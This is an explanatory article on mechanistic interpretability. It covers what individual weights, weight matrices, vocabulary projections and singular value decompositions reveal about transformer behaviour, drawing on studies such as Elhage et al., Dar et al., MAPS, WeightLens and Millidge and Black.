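# Reading neural network weights: what single weights and weight matrices can and cannot tell us about a whole model

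## What would it mean to read a network's weights?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on a large number of stored values, called weights or parameters. A training procedure starts with random weights and adjusts them little by little until the network does well on a set of examples. After that, the weights stay fixed. The language models behind chatbots have billions of them.

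Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings. Most researchers in the field run a network and record what happens inside it. Some instead study the weights without running the network, often one table of weights or even a single weight at a time, and try to work out what those weights do. Others doubt that part of the weights, taken alone, reveals much about what the whole network does.

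### A network small enough to read

An example network has two inputs, two neurons (A and B) and one output. Each neuron multiplies the two inputs by its weights, adds up the results, adds a constant that training also sets, and replaces any negative total with zero. After training, all four weights from the inputs to the neurons are 1, the constant is 0 for A and −1 for B, and the output is A minus twice B. The four weights between inputs and neurons form a weight matrix, a table that turns one list of numbers into another.

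| Inputs | Neuron A | Neuron B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers under A and B are activations, which the network computes from each row's inputs. The weights are the same in every row. The output is 1 when exactly one input is 1, a rule called "exclusive or".

No single weight is enough to identify that rule. The matrix holds four identical numbers and only adds the two inputs together, twice. The network computes the rule only when the matrix is combined with the constant −1 and the output weight −2. The sizes of the weights don't help much either, because multiplying both weights into neuron A by 10 and its output weight by 0.1 leaves the network's outputs unchanged.

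### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes them in a way that is useful for reading weights. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each token in an embedding table. That list starts the residual stream, a running list of numbers at each position in the text. Every layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, then adds its result back in. At the end, an unembedding table turns the stream into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

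An attention layer moves information between positions. It consists of several attention heads, each with a query, a key, a value and an output matrix. Each head multiplies the stream at the current position by the query matrix, and the stream at every position up to and including the current one by the key matrix. Comparing the results determines how much the head takes from each position. The value matrix selects what to take, and the output matrix writes it into the stream at the current position. In symbols, with $x$ for the stream, the shares are $A = \mathrm{softmax}(x^T W_Q^T W_K x)$, and the product $W_O W_V$ determines what the head moves. Elhage and colleagues stress that selecting positions and moving information are separable, so a researcher can study each on its own.

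An MLP layer processes each position separately. One matrix computes the neurons' inputs from the stream, and a second writes their outputs back to it. There are typically four times as many neurons as numbers in the stream. The layer has the same structure as the two-neuron network but is much larger.

Because the stream is only a sum, its individual numbers have no fixed meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, and make matching rotations to every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. Nearly every entry in those matrices would change. So to interpret a matrix's entries, a reader first has to multiply it by the matrices that connect it to something with a known meaning, such as tokens.

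The clearest case is a transformer with no layers, which has only an embedding table and an unembedding table. Their product, $W_U W_E$, is a grid with one number for every ordered pair of tokens, measuring how much the first token raises the score of the second as the next token. This grid is the entire model, so reading it amounts to reading the whole model. At best, such a model can match how often one token follows another in its training text. In larger transformers, the same product is one term among many, and it seems to help with pairs such as "Barack" and "Obama".

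A single attention layer makes this much harder. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the grid showing what one head copies has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of such a model to understanding a large database. They know how it works, but it contains far too much for anyone to hold in mind. Their small models also leave out two parts that most working transformers have: MLP layers, which they had much less success with, and normalisation, which rescales the stream by an amount that depends on the input.

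### Measuring what a part does

Ablation means removing a part, usually by setting it to zero, and measuring how the output changes. Ablating the output weight −2 in the small network changes the answer for the inputs 1, 1 from 0 to 2 and leaves the other three answers unchanged.

The usual measure of a language model's performance is cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a lot of text. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, the same as if it were picking at random from four equally likely options.

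KL divergence, $\sum p \ln(p/q)$, measures how far one set of predicted probabilities $q$ is from another set $p$. It is zero when the two agree. Researchers use it to measure how much an ablation changes a model's predictions. This differs from measuring the change in loss, because an ablation can change the predictions a lot without making them worse, and can even improve them.

Superposition, in which a model stores more features (properties of the input that it keeps track of) than its stream has dimensions, causes much of the trouble in reading weights. A stream of two numbers can hold two features at right angles to each other. It can hold three if their directions are 120 degrees apart, but then anything that reads one feature also picks up each of the others multiplied by −1/2. Large models seem to be under heavy pressure to use superposition. Elhage and colleagues calculate that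 halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the layers so far contain 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Each number in the stream then has to serve many features at once.

### Why anyone would want to read weights

Weights are the same for every input, so a correct reading of them would cover inputs that nobody thought to test, including the rare ones that matter for safety. A finding about activations covers the inputs that someone tried, and misses any behaviour that none of them triggered. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), which studies an image model, notes that activation-based methods also need large collections of images just to gather the activations, while the weights can be analysed directly. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) similarly says that building a reliable overall picture from activations often takes a lot of work over a whole dataset.

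Researchers often compare reading a network's weights to reading source code. Elhage and colleagues liken their work to turning a compiled program back into something a programmer can read. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a 2026 note from Anthropic, describes the ambition as reading a network like a computer program, so that the description does not depend on context. *Paper Summary* (May 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, calls parameters "neural code" and activations the model's "thoughts". The comparison is most literal in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), where a language model receives another network's weights as text and cannot run the network.

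The comparison is good up to a point, but a programmer names variables and puts separate jobs in separate functions, while a trained network has no such names or divisions. Even in ordinary code, a reader who understands one line perfectly may not know what the program is for. A weight's effect also depends on the input, even though the weight itself stays the same. The −2 in the small network matters only when the input makes neuron B active.

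### Three strengths of claim

"This is what these weights do" can mean at least three things, and they need different evidence.

The weakest claim is a *matrix claim*, which describes what a matrix does to any list of numbers it is given. In the small network, the first matrix adds the two inputs and passes the sum to both neurons. This is true for any two inputs, and we can check it by arithmetic, without any data.

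A *contribution claim* is about what a part adds to the output on the data the network receives. Suppose someone uses the small network only where the two inputs are never both 1. Neuron B then stays at zero, and the −2, the largest weight in the network, contributes nothing. Inspecting the −2 alone can't reveal this, because it depends on the data. This also happens in real models. In the tiny language model of *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, the strongest direct connection from the token "IN" favours "utions" as the next token, but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text.

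A *whole-model claim* is about what the entire network does on all inputs. "The network computes exclusive or" is true for the zeros and ones in the table, but not for all inputs. Given 3 and 0, neuron A comes to 3, neuron B to 2, and the output is −1. So even for a network with a handful of weights, the claim needs a stated range of inputs. Four runs are enough to check it for zeros and ones. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10<sup>47</sup> possible inputs of just ten tokens, which is too many to run. Establishing a whole-model claim there takes either a proof or an argument for why the untested inputs should behave like the tested ones.

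It is easy to move from one of these claims to the next without enough evidence. For example, a researcher may find that a matrix links two words, which is a matrix claim, and then write that the model "uses" the link or "knows" the fact it seems to express. Sometimes that is right, but it needs evidence beyond the matrix itself. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) warns against this step, using "myopic" to describe methods that examine individual components rather than the network as a whole.

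### An older version of the dispute

Cognitive scientists had much of this argument in the 1980s, over far smaller networks. Connectionists, who modelled the mind with such networks, held that knowledge lies in the connections. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, wrote that the weights play the role of the program in a conventional computer, but he did not think anyone could read that program line by line. He treated each weight as a soft constraint. A positive weight from one unit to another means roughly "if the first is active, the second should be too". Other constraints can override any one of these, so soft constraints "have no implications singly", and the right value for one weight typically depends on all the rest. In his view, concepts are patterns of activity across many units. Smolensky said he was formulating a hypothesis about how to model thinking,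 not arguing for its scientific merit.

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, turned the idea into an argument about belief and illustrated it with a trained network. Their Network A had 16 inputs, four hidden neurons and one output, with 68 connection weights plus the constants. They trained it to judge 16 propositions, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false), until it answered above 0.9 for every true one and below 0.1 for every false one. It also judged some new propositions correctly, accepting "Cats have legs" and rejecting "Cats have scales". But they could find no weight or group of weights that stood for "Dogs have fur", because judging each proposition used many weights, each of which also helped with many other propositions. They then trained a Network B on the same 16 propositions plus "Fish have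 eggs". Its weights differed from Network A's in many places, and they could not pick out the added fact from those differences.

They were arguing against common sense psychology, which treats beliefs as separate things. A person can forget where the car keys are without forgetting anything else, or can act on one belief and not on another that is equally relevant. In a network like theirs, they argued, it makes no sense to ask which stored belief affected the output. Activations can't serve as lasting beliefs either, because people go on believing that kangaroos are marsupials for years without thinking about it, whereas an activation pattern is gone as soon as the input changes. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, draws the same distinction for current AI systems, placing active judgements in the activations and any standing beliefs in the weights.

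The 1990 argument's comparison between the two networks is weaker than it looks, because networks that start from different random values usually end up with different weights everywhere, even when trained on identical data. Widespread differences don't show that the extra fact is spread out. The argument's conclusion, that common sense is wrong about beliefs, also depends on the mind working like these networks. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that the weights might store the propositions separately in some hidden form, just as a document's sentences remain separate when a computer scatters them across its memory. They had no argument that this was impossible and granted that finding such a code would seriously undermine their case, but they thought it was up to their critics to show that one was likely. Goodfire's method in effect searches for such a code by splitting a language model's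 weights into pieces and looking for those needed only for particular jobs.

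## How are weight matrices read through the neurons and words they connect?

A weight measures how strongly one thing in a network affects another, so it means little unless you know what the two things are. To identify them in image models, researchers have used pictures of what each neuron responds to. For language models, they mostly use the vocabulary, because these models take in and produce words.

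### Neurons with pictures for names

*Visualizing Weights* (2021) describes how researchers in the Circuits project, which tried to reverse-engineer the image classifier InceptionV1, examined the model's weights. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues were surprised by how rarely anyone did this beyond the first layer. First-layer weights are easy to display because they connect directly to the red, green and blue values of an image. Deeper weights connect neurons to other neurons. Their values are easy to look up but have no meaning without the context of the rest of the network.

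Voss and colleagues interpret the weights between two neurons by showing a picture of what each neuron responds to. They make these pictures with feature visualisation, a technique that adjusts an image until it strongly activates a chosen neuron, and compare them to variable names in a program. InceptionV1 applies the same neurons at every place in an image, so the connection from one neuron to another is a small grid, with one weight for each relative position. One neuron that responds to cars, for example, has weights that increase its activation when windows appear in the upper part of its input area and wheels in the lower part.

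The neurons' names come from feature visualisation rather than from the weights, and feature visualisation has to run the network many times to adjust each image. A reading of the weights is therefore only as reliable as these images, and a single image can't show everything a neuron responds to if it responds to several unrelated things.

Many interesting connections also run across more than one layer. To find them, Voss and colleagues multiply the matrices in between and treat every nonlinear step, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, as linear. They call the results "expanded weights". Elhage and colleagues call the same kind of product in transformers "virtual weights". Such a product can reveal a simpler pattern than the individual layers do. For example, one InceptionV1 neuron combines many neurons that tell black and white from colour, and its expanded weights show that together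 they detect an absence of colour in the centre.

The shortcut fails for neurons that detect boundaries between fine and coarse texture. These neurons respond to a change in either direction, but the two directions cancel when their weights are combined. Suppose one neuron computes *a* − *b*, another computes *b* − *a*, both replace negative results with zero, and a third neuron adds the two. The third neuron's value is the size of the difference between *a* and *b*, so it depends on both inputs. But multiplying the weights along each path and adding the results gives 1 − 1 = 0 for *a* and −1 + 1 = 0 for *b*, as if neither had any effect.

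So expanded weights support a claim about the weight matrix of a linear approximation to the network, and that approximation can be wrong about the real neuron. Voss and colleagues also generally looked only at the largest weights, because there were far too many small ones to go through. They said they didn't know how much they were missing by leaving the small ones out.

### What an attention head looks for and what it writes

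A transformer's residual stream has no neurons to visualize, so Elhage and colleagues multiply each attention head's matrices by the embedding and unembedding tables. Each entry in the resulting matrices connects one word to another.

The derivation is short for a model with one attention layer and no MLP layers. Write $t_i$ for the word at position $i$, as a list with a 1 in that word's place and zeros elsewhere. The stream at that position starts as $W_E t_i$. A head at position $i$ scores an earlier position $j$ by comparing a query with a key:

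$$(W_Q W_E t_i)^T (W_K W_E t_j) = t_i^T \, (W_E^T W_Q^T W_K W_E) \, t_j$$

The product in brackets is a grid with one row and one column for each word in the vocabulary. It gives the score for attending from any current word to any earlier word. If the head attends to position $j$, it writes $W_O W_V W_E t_j$ into the stream, and the unembedding table turns that into $W_U W_O W_V W_E t_j$. This gives a second grid, $W_U W_O W_V W_E$, for how much attending to each word raises or lowers the score of every possible next word. Putting everything together, the model's scores for the next word are

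$$W_U W_E t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij} \, (W_U W_O^h W_V^h W_E) \, t_j$$

where $A^h_{ij}$ is the share of head $h$'s attention that goes from position $i$ to position $j$. The first term is the word-pair grid of the model with no layers, and each head adds a term of its own.

Here is how a head that copies words might look with a vocabulary of "the", "cat" and "dog". The first row comes from the query-key grid and the other three make up the output-value grid.

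| | the | cat | dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for attending from "the" to … | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Attending to "the" changes the score of … by | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Attending to "cat" changes the score of … by | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Attending to "dog" changes the score of … by | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Suppose the text is "the dog the". At the last word, the head gives the three positions scores of 0, 3 and 0, which softmax turns into shares of about 5%, 91% and 5%. The head then weights the lower rows by those shares, raising "dog" by about 3.6, "cat" by 0.9 and "the" by 0.2. If the text had been "the cat the", the same weights would have raised "cat" the most. The large numbers on the diagonal of the output-value grid do the copying, and the query-key grid restricts it to places where the copied word makes sense.

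Elhage and colleagues found this pattern throughout their one-layer models. They call each instance a skip-trigram, because it involves an earlier token, the current token and the next one, with a gap after the first. Some skip-trigrams copy parts of words. If " Ralph" appeared earlier and the current token is "R", one kind of head predicts "alph". Others store associations, such as "Israel" followed later by "K" and then "nes". This example makes sense only to a reader who knows that Israel's parliament is the Knesset.

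Each grid has billions of entries, so they also used eigenvalues to detect copying automatically. An eigenvector of a grid is a mix of words that the grid only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the rescaling factor. The output-value grid above has eigenvalues 5, 3 and 2. A random grid would have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, so mostly positive eigenvalues suggest copying. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model copied. Elhage and colleagues point out that the test isn't conclusive. For example, a two-word grid with rows (−1, 2) and (−4, 5) has positive eigenvalues, 1 and 3, but attending to the first word lowers that word's own score.

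The best argument Elhage and colleagues give for reading these grids may be that the grids explain a mistake that would otherwise look baffling. If a single head makes "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely, it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. This happens because one grid links "keep" to "in" and "at", the other links "keep" to "mind" and "bay", and no part of the head links all three words at once. Elhage and colleagues frequently saw errors of this kind in the grids.

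For this very simple model, the grids nearly support a claim about the whole model, because they rewrite its computation exactly, apart from normalisation and the treatment of word positions. Individual entries can still be misread. A zero may mean only that another head already performs the same function, and attention scores can't be compared between different current words because softmax is applied to each current word separately.

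With a second attention layer, a head's own grids are no longer enough. Elhage and colleagues found what they call induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy whatever came after it. They depend on a first-layer head that has already written, at each position, which word came just before. The second-layer head matches the current word against that note. Its ordinary query-key grid compares the current word with the word at the earlier position itself, so it misses the match. The match appears only after multiplying through the first-layer head as well:

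$$W_E^T W_Q^T W_K \, (W_O W_V)_{\text{first layer}} \, W_E$$

A test on repeated sequences of random tokens confirmed the explanation: the heads still found the right place, even though ordinary word statistics are no help there. This result supports a claim about what the heads contribute to the model's behavior, which the matrices alone would not. But the number of paths through pairs of heads grows with the square of the number of layers, and the number through triples grows with the cube. The method also can't be applied to MLP layers, which hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, because no single matrix product can represent their nonlinear step.

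### Turning every weight into words

Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended the approach to all the weights of ordinary transformers, mainly GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019. How strongly an MLP neuron responds depends on the dot product of the stream $x$ with $k$, the weights through which the neuron reads the stream. If $E$ is the embedding table, with one column per word, and $E'$ is a matrix that undoes it, so that $EE' = I$, then

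$$x^T k = (x^T E)(E' k)$$

Earlier research had found that $x^T E$, the stream expressed as scores over words, often makes sense to a human reader. Dar and colleagues reasoned that $E'k$ should make sense too, since the two are multiplied together. They treated attention matrices the same way. The method has to be justified by experiments, because the algebraic identity behind it holds for any table $E$ with an $E'$ that undoes it, including a random one.

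Nobody can read 50,000 scores, so a reader looks only at the top few dozen words. Dar and colleagues tested how well shortened lists preserve the original dot products. When they kept 1,000 scores per vector, the standard mathematical inverse got a similarity score of only 0.10, while the transpose of the embedding table got 0.83, so they used the transpose. Their vocabulary projection in effect lists the words whose embeddings best match a weight vector, which is easier to read but no longer an exact rewriting.

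They picked heads by hand from the 384 in GPT-2 medium and listed the strongest word pairs for each. One head links Indian cities and states, such as "Chennai" and "Mumbai". Another links the first letter or first consonant of a word to its last token, as in "R" and "senal" for "arsenal". A third links words for women to names such as "Marie" and "Anne". For the MLP layers, they showed neurons whose top 100 reading words and top 100 writing words overlapped by at least 15%. Only about 5% of neurons met this threshold. These are good examples of what the method can find, but they give little evidence of how often it finds anything.

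In a better test, Dar and colleagues ran GPT-2 medium on 60 film reviews, took the most active weight vectors in each layer, and checked whether their top words matched the top words of the residual stream at that point. The match was closer than with a stream from elsewhere in the data. This is weak support for a contribution claim, since the researchers didn't remove any vectors to see whether the output changed.

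#### What fine-tuning changed

Dar and colleagues also trained the top three layers of the smallest GPT-2 model to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, then projected the difference between the new and old weights onto the model's vocabulary. In a random sample, the differences often came out as words like "amazing", "masterpiece" and "incompetence", so someone who knew nothing about the extra training could have guessed its subject.

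The words appeared in the query, key and value matrices and in the reading weights of the MLP layers. They did not appear in the weights that add to the stream, which are the output matrices and the MLP layers' writing weights. Dar and colleagues call this curious and don't explain it. One possibility is that the new model had to produce a verdict instead of a next word, so what its upper layers wrote no longer needed to be expressible in the vocabulary. If so, a vocabulary projection will tend to miss changes in what a model writes to the stream whenever its output isn't words.

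#### Comparing different models

Two models trained separately have different numbers in their streams, but if they share a vocabulary, their projected weights are lists of scores over the same words. Dar and colleagues used this to compare copies of BERT, a Google language model, trained from different random weights. They measured how well the projected weight vectors of each layer in one copy correlated with those of each layer in the other, then found the best one-to-one matching of layers. Layers mostly matched the layer with the same number, but the matching looked random when the weights weren't projected.

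They then tried to connect two models through the vocabulary. They translated the stream from GPT-2 medium into word scores, translated those scores into the stream of the smaller model, and passed the result to the three layers trained on film reviews. In three of 11 attempts, the combination judged reviews with about 70% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The other eight did no better than chance. So the shared words can carry some information from one model to another, but not reliably.

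These readings leave out normalisation and the constants that layers add. They also treat each weight's output as if it went straight to the vocabulary, although in a 24-layer model most layers' outputs pass through many later layers first.

### Scoring heads for known operations

Picking heads by hand makes it hard to tell a real pattern from a coincidence. To address this, Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, chose in advance which operations to look for, such as mapping a country to its capital. Their method, MAPS, scores every head in a model on how well it performs each operation.

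The method starts with a list of word pairs for the operation, such as France and Paris. For each head it computes the output-value grid, here written $M$, with one row for each word the head might attend to. The head's score is the share of pairs in which the second word is among the $k$ highest entries in the first word's row:

$$\phi_R(M) = \frac{\text{number of pairs } (s,t) \text{ with } t \text{ in the top } k \text{ of row } s}{\text{number of pairs}}$$

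For most operations, $k$ was 10, or 25 for the Llama models, which have larger vocabularies. A head counts as carrying out the operation if it scores at least 15%. For the 43 country-capital pairs used with GPT-2, a head must get at least seven capitals right, and the best head in GPT-2 xl got 42.

A 15% threshold sounds lenient, so Elhelo and Geva ran the same test on random matrices with the same average and spread as the real ones. In five of the six models, no random matrix passed for any operation. In GPT-2 xl, five random matrices passed, compared with 250 of the model's 1,200 real heads. The scores therefore reflect something the models learned in training.

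MAPS reads weights, but in every model except the largest it also runs a small part of the network on one word at a time. Elhelo and Geva passed each word's embedding through the model's first MLP layer, including its normalisation step, and used the result in place of the embedding. This includes only the first of the nonlinear steps that earlier methods ignored.

#### Do the scores match what heads do?

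Elhelo and Geva tested 20 operations, including copying words, naming capitals, forming past tenses and translating into Spanish. They used six models released between 2019 and 2024, the largest being Meta's Llama-3.1 70B. To compare scores with behaviour, they ran each model on short prompts and took each head's output at the last word. For the prompt "This is a document about England", for example, they checked whether the output's top words included "London".

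In Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation across heads between the score from the weights and the score from running the model was 0.95 for copying names and 0.85 for capitals, but only 0.36 for giving a word's last letter and 0.45 for linking a job to its workplace. The test is biased toward agreement, because it projects the head's output onto the vocabulary in the same way as the method it is checking. It still shows that readings from isolated words often remain accurate in a sentence. They were also mostly accurate for names that the model splits into several tokens, which the original word lists had excluded.

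Context can still change what a head does. One head in GPT-2 small scored 0.88 for copying names when only its weights were analysed. It copied names only 23% of the time on the prompt "This is a document about …", but 92% of the time when the prompt was a list of names, each followed by a copy of itself. The output-value grid describes what the head writes when it attends to a word. MAPS doesn't analyse the query-key grid, which helps determine whether the head attends to that word.

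Ablation gives stronger evidence. Elhelo and Geva set the highest-scoring heads for an operation to zero at the last position of a prompt and measured how often the model still answered correctly. For comparison, they removed the same number of random heads. The table shows some of the results as shares of correct answers.

| Model and operation | Before | Without the top-scoring heads | Without random heads |
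|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B, country to capital | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Pythia 12B, adjective to comparative | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1 70B, country to capital | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1 70B, noun to pronoun | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, English to Spanish | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

The result for capitals in Pythia 12B is striking, especially because the model did as well as before on other tasks without those heads. It supports a contribution claim about the whole group of 75 removed heads, only 31 of which had passed the 15% threshold, but not about any one head. The last two rows show the opposite problem. Llama-3.1 70B answered just as well without the 154 heads that scored highest for turning nouns into pronouns. Either those heads don't do this job in practice, or the model has other ways of doing it, and we can't tell which from their weights.

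#### Finding operations nobody listed

A fixed list of operations can't reveal ones that aren't on it, so Elhelo and Geva also looked for the words that each head affects most, by measuring how much the head's matrices stretch each word's embedding. They took the top 30 words for each head, listed the five words that each maps to most strongly, and asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to describe any pattern. It described one for 62% of the 2,224 heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B. One head turns weeks into months and months into years. Another links "Roosevelt" to years such as 1943, and a third links "Jedi" to "lightsaber". Patterns were less common in early layers, where the stream may not yet hold anything that looks like a next word. Other researchers split a matrix into its strongest directions and project those onto the vocabulary.

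Five graduate students checked the descriptions for 272 of the heads. They agreed with GPT-4o in 80% of cases about whether there was a pattern. In 87% of its errors, GPT-4o had described a pattern that wasn't there. The students judged lists of words, not what the heads did in a running model, so their ratings support only claims about the matrices. A description may also cover just one of a head's functions. In GPT-2 xl, 38% of the heads that passed the earlier test did so for more than one kind of operation, such as grammatical and factual ones.

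### Describing features from their weights

MLP neurons are harder to describe than attention heads because a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things. Researchers have tried to get around this by training substitutes for MLP layers, called transcoders. A transcoder has far more units, called features, than the layer it imitates, but uses only a few of them on any input. Each feature reads from the stream with one list of weights and writes to it with another. Because the original layer's nonlinear step is gone, the direct connection from an earlier feature to a later one is the dot product of the earlier feature's write weights and the later feature's read weights, multiplied by how active the earlier feature is.

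Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, use these connections in a method called WeightLens. It works through the model from the first layer up:

1. Project a feature's reading weights onto the vocabulary and keep only words whose scores are far above the rest.
2. Find earlier features with unusually strong connections to this one, and add the words already attached to them.
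3. Run the model on each candidate word and drop any word that fails to activate the feature.
4. Project the feature's writing weights onto the vocabulary to find the words it promotes.

The method assumes that only unusually strong connections are meaningful, and that if the weights strongly favour a word, the feature should respond to it in any context. The third step checks the second assumption word by word, because a strong connection can be useless in practice, like the one from "IN" to "utions" in Anthropic's tiny language model.

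WeightLens found words that passed the check for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Google's Gemma-2-2b and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. Golimblevskaia and colleagues compared its descriptions for Gemma with ones from the usual method, in which a language model describes a feature from texts that strongly activate it. Clarity tests whether a description is specific enough to generate new text that activates the feature, though a description can pass this test and still omit much of what the feature responds to. In layer 21, WeightLens scored 0.71 for clarity, compared with 0.50 for descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public database of features. WeightLens did slightly worse on purity, which tests whether the feature responds to anything besides the described concept, scoring 0.65 against 0.73.

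Faithfulness scores, which measure whether turning a feature up pushes the model's output towards the described concept, were very low. Neither WeightLens nor the methods that use activations scored above 0.05 in any layer tested. Golimblevskaia and colleagues suggest that similar concepts are spread over many features and layers, so changing one feature makes little difference. The results give much stronger support to claims about which words activate a feature than to claims about what the feature contributes to the output. They also describe the transcoder's weights, and a transcoder only approximates the MLP layer that the model uses.

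Many of the features that WeightLens can't describe depend on context, so Golimblevskaia and colleagues built a second method, CircuitLens, which runs the model and traces back through the attention heads to find which earlier words activated a feature. One feature in Gemma's layer 12 responds to a wide variety of words with nothing obvious in common. Tracing the earlier words showed that it responds to things the text has already mentioned or introduces with words like "this" or "the former", a pattern that no list of vocabulary items could have expressed.

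## What does splitting a matrix into its strongest directions show?

Projecting a single neuron's weights onto the vocabulary often gives a jumble of words. Beren Millidge and Sid Black, of the AI company Conjecture, tried this on GPT-2 and thought the readable neurons in earlier work were exceptions. They suspected neurons were the wrong thing to project, so they used singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard method in linear algebra, to split weight matrices into directions that combine many neurons, and projected those instead.

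### How the split works

SVD writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces. Each piece has a read direction $v$, a write direction $u$ and a strength $\sigma$, also known as a singular value:

$$W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^T + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^T + \dots$$

Given an input, a piece measures how far the input points along $v$, multiplies that by $\sigma$, and writes that much of $u$ to the output. The read directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the write directions. Here is a small example:

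$$\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\3&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

The piece with all 2s has a strength of 4 and both reads and writes along (0.71, 0.71). It adds the two inputs and sends twice the total to each output. The other piece has a strength of 2, reads along (0.71, −0.71) and writes along (−0.71, 0.71). It takes the first input minus the second, then subtracts that difference from the first output and adds it to the second. For the input (1, 0), the pieces write (2, 2) and (−1, 1), which add up to the full matrix's output, (1, 3).

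Reversing both $u$ and $v$ leaves a piece unchanged, so neither end of a direction is the "positive" one. The matrix's rank is the number of pieces with a strength above zero. In GPT-2 medium, the product of a head's output and value matrices has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, but its rank is 64 because the head passes everything through a list of 64 numbers.

### Themes in GPT-2's directions

In *The Singular Value Decompositions of Transformer Weight Matrices Are Highly Interpretable*, Millidge and Black (2022) decomposed the output-value matrices of attention heads and the input and output matrices of MLP layers, mostly in GPT-2 medium. They projected each read or write direction with the same dimension as the residual stream onto the vocabulary to get a list of words.

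Many of the lists had a clear theme. One head in layer 22 has separate directions for writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. Another has a direction with words about fire at one end and words about ice at the other. Random matrices produced no themes. The strongest direction usually had no clear theme either, and its list contained only very common or very rare words. Brown, who had worked on a similar study of image models, replied that the strongest direction was less interpretable there too, and in one model tended to respond to a fur or hair texture found in many kinds of image.

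To measure how often themes appeared, Millidge and Black examined 40 directions in each of GPT-2 medium's 24 MLP input matrices. They counted a direction as interpretable if roughly 70–80% of its words fitted one theme, and rejected those that clearly mixed several. The share of interpretable directions rose steadily with depth. Within a matrix, it was highest for directions of medium strength.

They then had GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, label the 30 strongest directions of each MLP matrix in three sizes of GPT-2, and used a second prompt to check its answers. About 40–50% of directions passed this check in early layers, and 80–90% passed in later ones. But the earlier peak at middling strengths did not reappear, which Millidge and Black call a major inconsistency.

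The labels may be unreliable. Millidge and Black say that GPT-3 tended to invent themes and that its answers depended heavily on the examples in the prompt, some of which were wrong. One example described a list as mostly prepositions when only five of its 15 items were. Another accepted "no shared semantic meaning" as the answer for a list that included "balloon", "flying", "feather", "Wings" and "Winged". These mistakes are in opposite directions, so it's hard to tell whether the percentages are too high or too low.

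### Removing a direction

A readable list is evidence about the matrix, but it doesn't show that the model uses the direction. To test whether the model does, Millidge and Black removed a direction by subtracting its piece, $\sigma u v^T$, from the matrix. They removed the fire direction from a head in layer 22 and gave the model a prompt that made "fire" a strongly expected word. The log-probability of "fire" fell much further than it did when they removed other directions, and it rose when they removed a direction for ice.

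This is decent evidence that the direction contributes on that prompt. However, removing one direction rarely changed the model's overall behaviour. Millidge and Black attribute this to redundancy, with many layers doing similar processing at once. A reader asked what would happen if they removed every uninterpretable direction, or every interpretable one. Millidge and Black hadn't tried this and suspected that it would do too much damage. The experiment would have been useful, because a model could have hundreds of readable directions and still rely mostly on the others.

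### Reasons to doubt the directions

Readers of the post raised several objections, and one of them concerns directions with nearly equal strengths. Compare these two matrices:

$$\begin{pmatrix}3.01&0\\0&2.99\end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix}3&0.01\\0.01&3\end{pmatrix}$$

The two matrices differ by at most 0.01 in any entry, and both have strengths of 3.01 and 2.99. But the left-hand matrix has directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), while the right-hand one has (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). A tiny change in the weights has turned the directions by 45 degrees. If the first number stood for cats and the second for dogs, a reader would find "cats" and "dogs" in one matrix, and "cats plus dogs" and "cats minus dogs" in the other. When the strengths are exactly equal, any pair of directions at right angles is equally valid. When the strengths are well apart, small changes barely turn the directions.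 Adding the same 0.01s to a matrix with strengths of 4 and 2 turns them by less than a third of a degree.

The reader who raised this had seen a plot in which most of a head's strengths looked like either about 10 or about 0. Millidge and Black replied that the plot was misleading because its scale had to include the sudden drop to zero after the 64th direction. Plotted properly, the strengths declined roughly exponentially to about 0.6, and they thought no two were close enough to cause trouble. This answers the worst version of the objection, but if 64 strengths fall smoothly from 10 to 0.6, each is only about 4% smaller than the one before, so a modest amount of noise in the weights could still mix neighbouring directions. Adding noise to the matrix and decomposing it again would show how much they mix.

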